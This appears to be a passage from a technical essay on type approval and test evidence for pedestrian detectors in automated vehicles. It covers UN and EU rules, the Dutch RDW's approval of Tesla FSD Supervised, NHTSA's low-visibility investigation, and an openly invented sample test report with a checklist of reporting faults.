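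UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for systems that drive at up to 60 km/h. The system must also detect traffic across the neighbouring lanes. These requirements set minimum ranges rather than minimum detection rates. The UN's broader framework for automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale. It assesses how the whole vehicle behaves, so an mAP can only be supporting evidence.

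EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles, and guidance by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains its requirements and how to provide evidence for them. The regulation mentions $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole vehicle, which manufacturers can use to set their own criteria. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate directly would take 30 million hours of operation without a death, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night.

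An assessor can still use the figure to derive a limit for the detector. Suppose a shuttle meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, one in ten late detections kills the person, and nothing else causes deaths. The highest acceptable rate $p$ of late detections then follows from

$$0.01 \times p \times 0.1 = 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 10^{-4}$$

This rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches to demonstrate. The result depends entirely on the two assumed numbers, so the safety case has to justify them. An independent emergency brake could relax the requirement on the detector if it doesn't miss the same pedestrians.

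### Type approval at the Dutch vehicle authority

According to the Dutch government's guide *Vehicle type approval*, European type approval confirms that an initial production model meets the requirements, and the manufacturer must guarantee that later products do too. But a retrained detector's output can differ from the approved one's on every image, even though the car looks identical, so a new version needs new tests.

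*Impact on how AI in automobile industry has affected the type approval* (Ravishankaran, 2021), a master's thesis from the University of Twente, also concerns the Netherlands Vehicle Authority (RDW). It divides the difficulties of approving AI software into data, model and security problems, and concentrates on data. Its experiments estimate the quality of the labels and of the training and test sets, as well as the uncertainty about where objects are. The thesis also compares its proposed measures with IoU and mAP and makes a recommendation for RDW's assessment process.

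Checking the data is a useful addition to Heindrich's two tests, because wrong labels in the test set can hide real failures. But Ravishankaran's experiments used the classifier ResNet-50 and the detector SSD-MobileNet on photographs from ImageNet, which wasn't made to represent traffic. They therefore demonstrate a procedure but can't supply a pass mark for driving on a street.

RDW's approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised in 2026 is a recent example of such an assessment. FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving", but the approved product is a driver assistance system. RDW examined it for more than a year and a half. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe, collected its own, and continues to monitor the system on the road. RDW considers it safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously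 and strictly. Because the approval assumes an attentive driver, it is not evidence that the detector would be good enough for a vehicle without one.

### The US investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks them afterwards. NHTSA began investigating FSD in 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Transport Topics reported that this step could provide the basis for a recall.

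The investigation concerns FSD's visibility monitor as much as its object detector. FSD relies on cameras, and the monitor is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them and alert the driver. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether it does so early enough for the driver to respond. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

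The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla has since updated the monitor, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). As of early October 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no recall.

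These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they include the number of vehicles but not the hours driven in glare or fog. The count of nine may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The crashes do show that a monitor needs a deadline as well as a detection rate. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues use, a driver travelling at 100 km/h who reacts within one second needs 81 metres to stop on a dry road. If a stopped car is ahead, the alert has to come at least 2.9 seconds before the driver would hit it. A monitor could recognise every foggy scene, and so have perfect separability, but still fail because it alerts the driver too late.

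### A model test report

The following report for an invented shuttle fits on one page:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Driverless operation on one city route at up to 30 km/h |
| System tested | Camera-LiDAR detector 4.2 and tracker 2.1 on the shuttle's own hardware, confidence threshold 0.5 |
| Conditions applied for | Day and night, dry and rain, and daytime fog with a visibility of at least 150 m |
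| Criterion, fixed before the test | The tracker confirms a pedestrian in the shuttle's path before the stopping distance (13 m dry, 23 m wet) and keeps the track. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of approaches fail in each condition. |
| Trials | 1,750 staged approaches over 90 days, with dummies of varied size, clothing and position. Developers had no access to the recordings. |
| False alarms | 2 needless emergency stops in 4,000 km. The upper bound is 1.6 per 1,000 km, and the limit is 2. |
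| Leaving the permitted conditions | The shuttle stopped safely in all of 300 separate drives into fog or night rain. The upper bound for failures is 1%. |
| Attached | Precision and recall for each class and distance, results with each sensor switched off, and recordings of every failure |
| Not tested | Snow, printed attacks, two sensor faults at once |
| Decision | Accept for dry days, dry nights and daytime rain. Refuse for fog and for rain at night. |

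The decision follows from the results for each condition:

| Condition | Approaches | Late or missed | 95% upper bound | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 600 | 0 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Dry, night | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Yes |
| Rain, day | 400 | 0 | 0.7% | Yes |
| Fog, day | 150 | 0 | 2.0% | Not shown |
| Rain, night | 0 | None observed | No bound | Not shown |

The shuttle passes on dry nights with one failure but doesn't pass in fog, where it had none. The 150 approaches in fog are too few to show that it meets the limit of 1%, and another 150 without a failure would be enough. The 1% limit keeps the example short. The calculation with $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour implies that a real service would need a much stricter limit or a second, independent means of stopping.

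An assessor should send a report back if it has any of these faults:

- It gives one mAP for the whole test, without the matching rule or the vehicle's confidence threshold.
- It counts frames as trials, or doesn't define a trial.
- It reports "no failures" without an upper bound.
- The manufacturer chose the pass mark after seeing the results, or adjusted the confidence threshold for each kind of weather.
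- It averages over conditions and leaves out the result for the worst one.
- It uses the dry stopping distance for wet roads.
- It reports misses but not false alarms, or the other way round.
- The software in the vehicle is newer than the software in the test.
- It lists nothing as untested.
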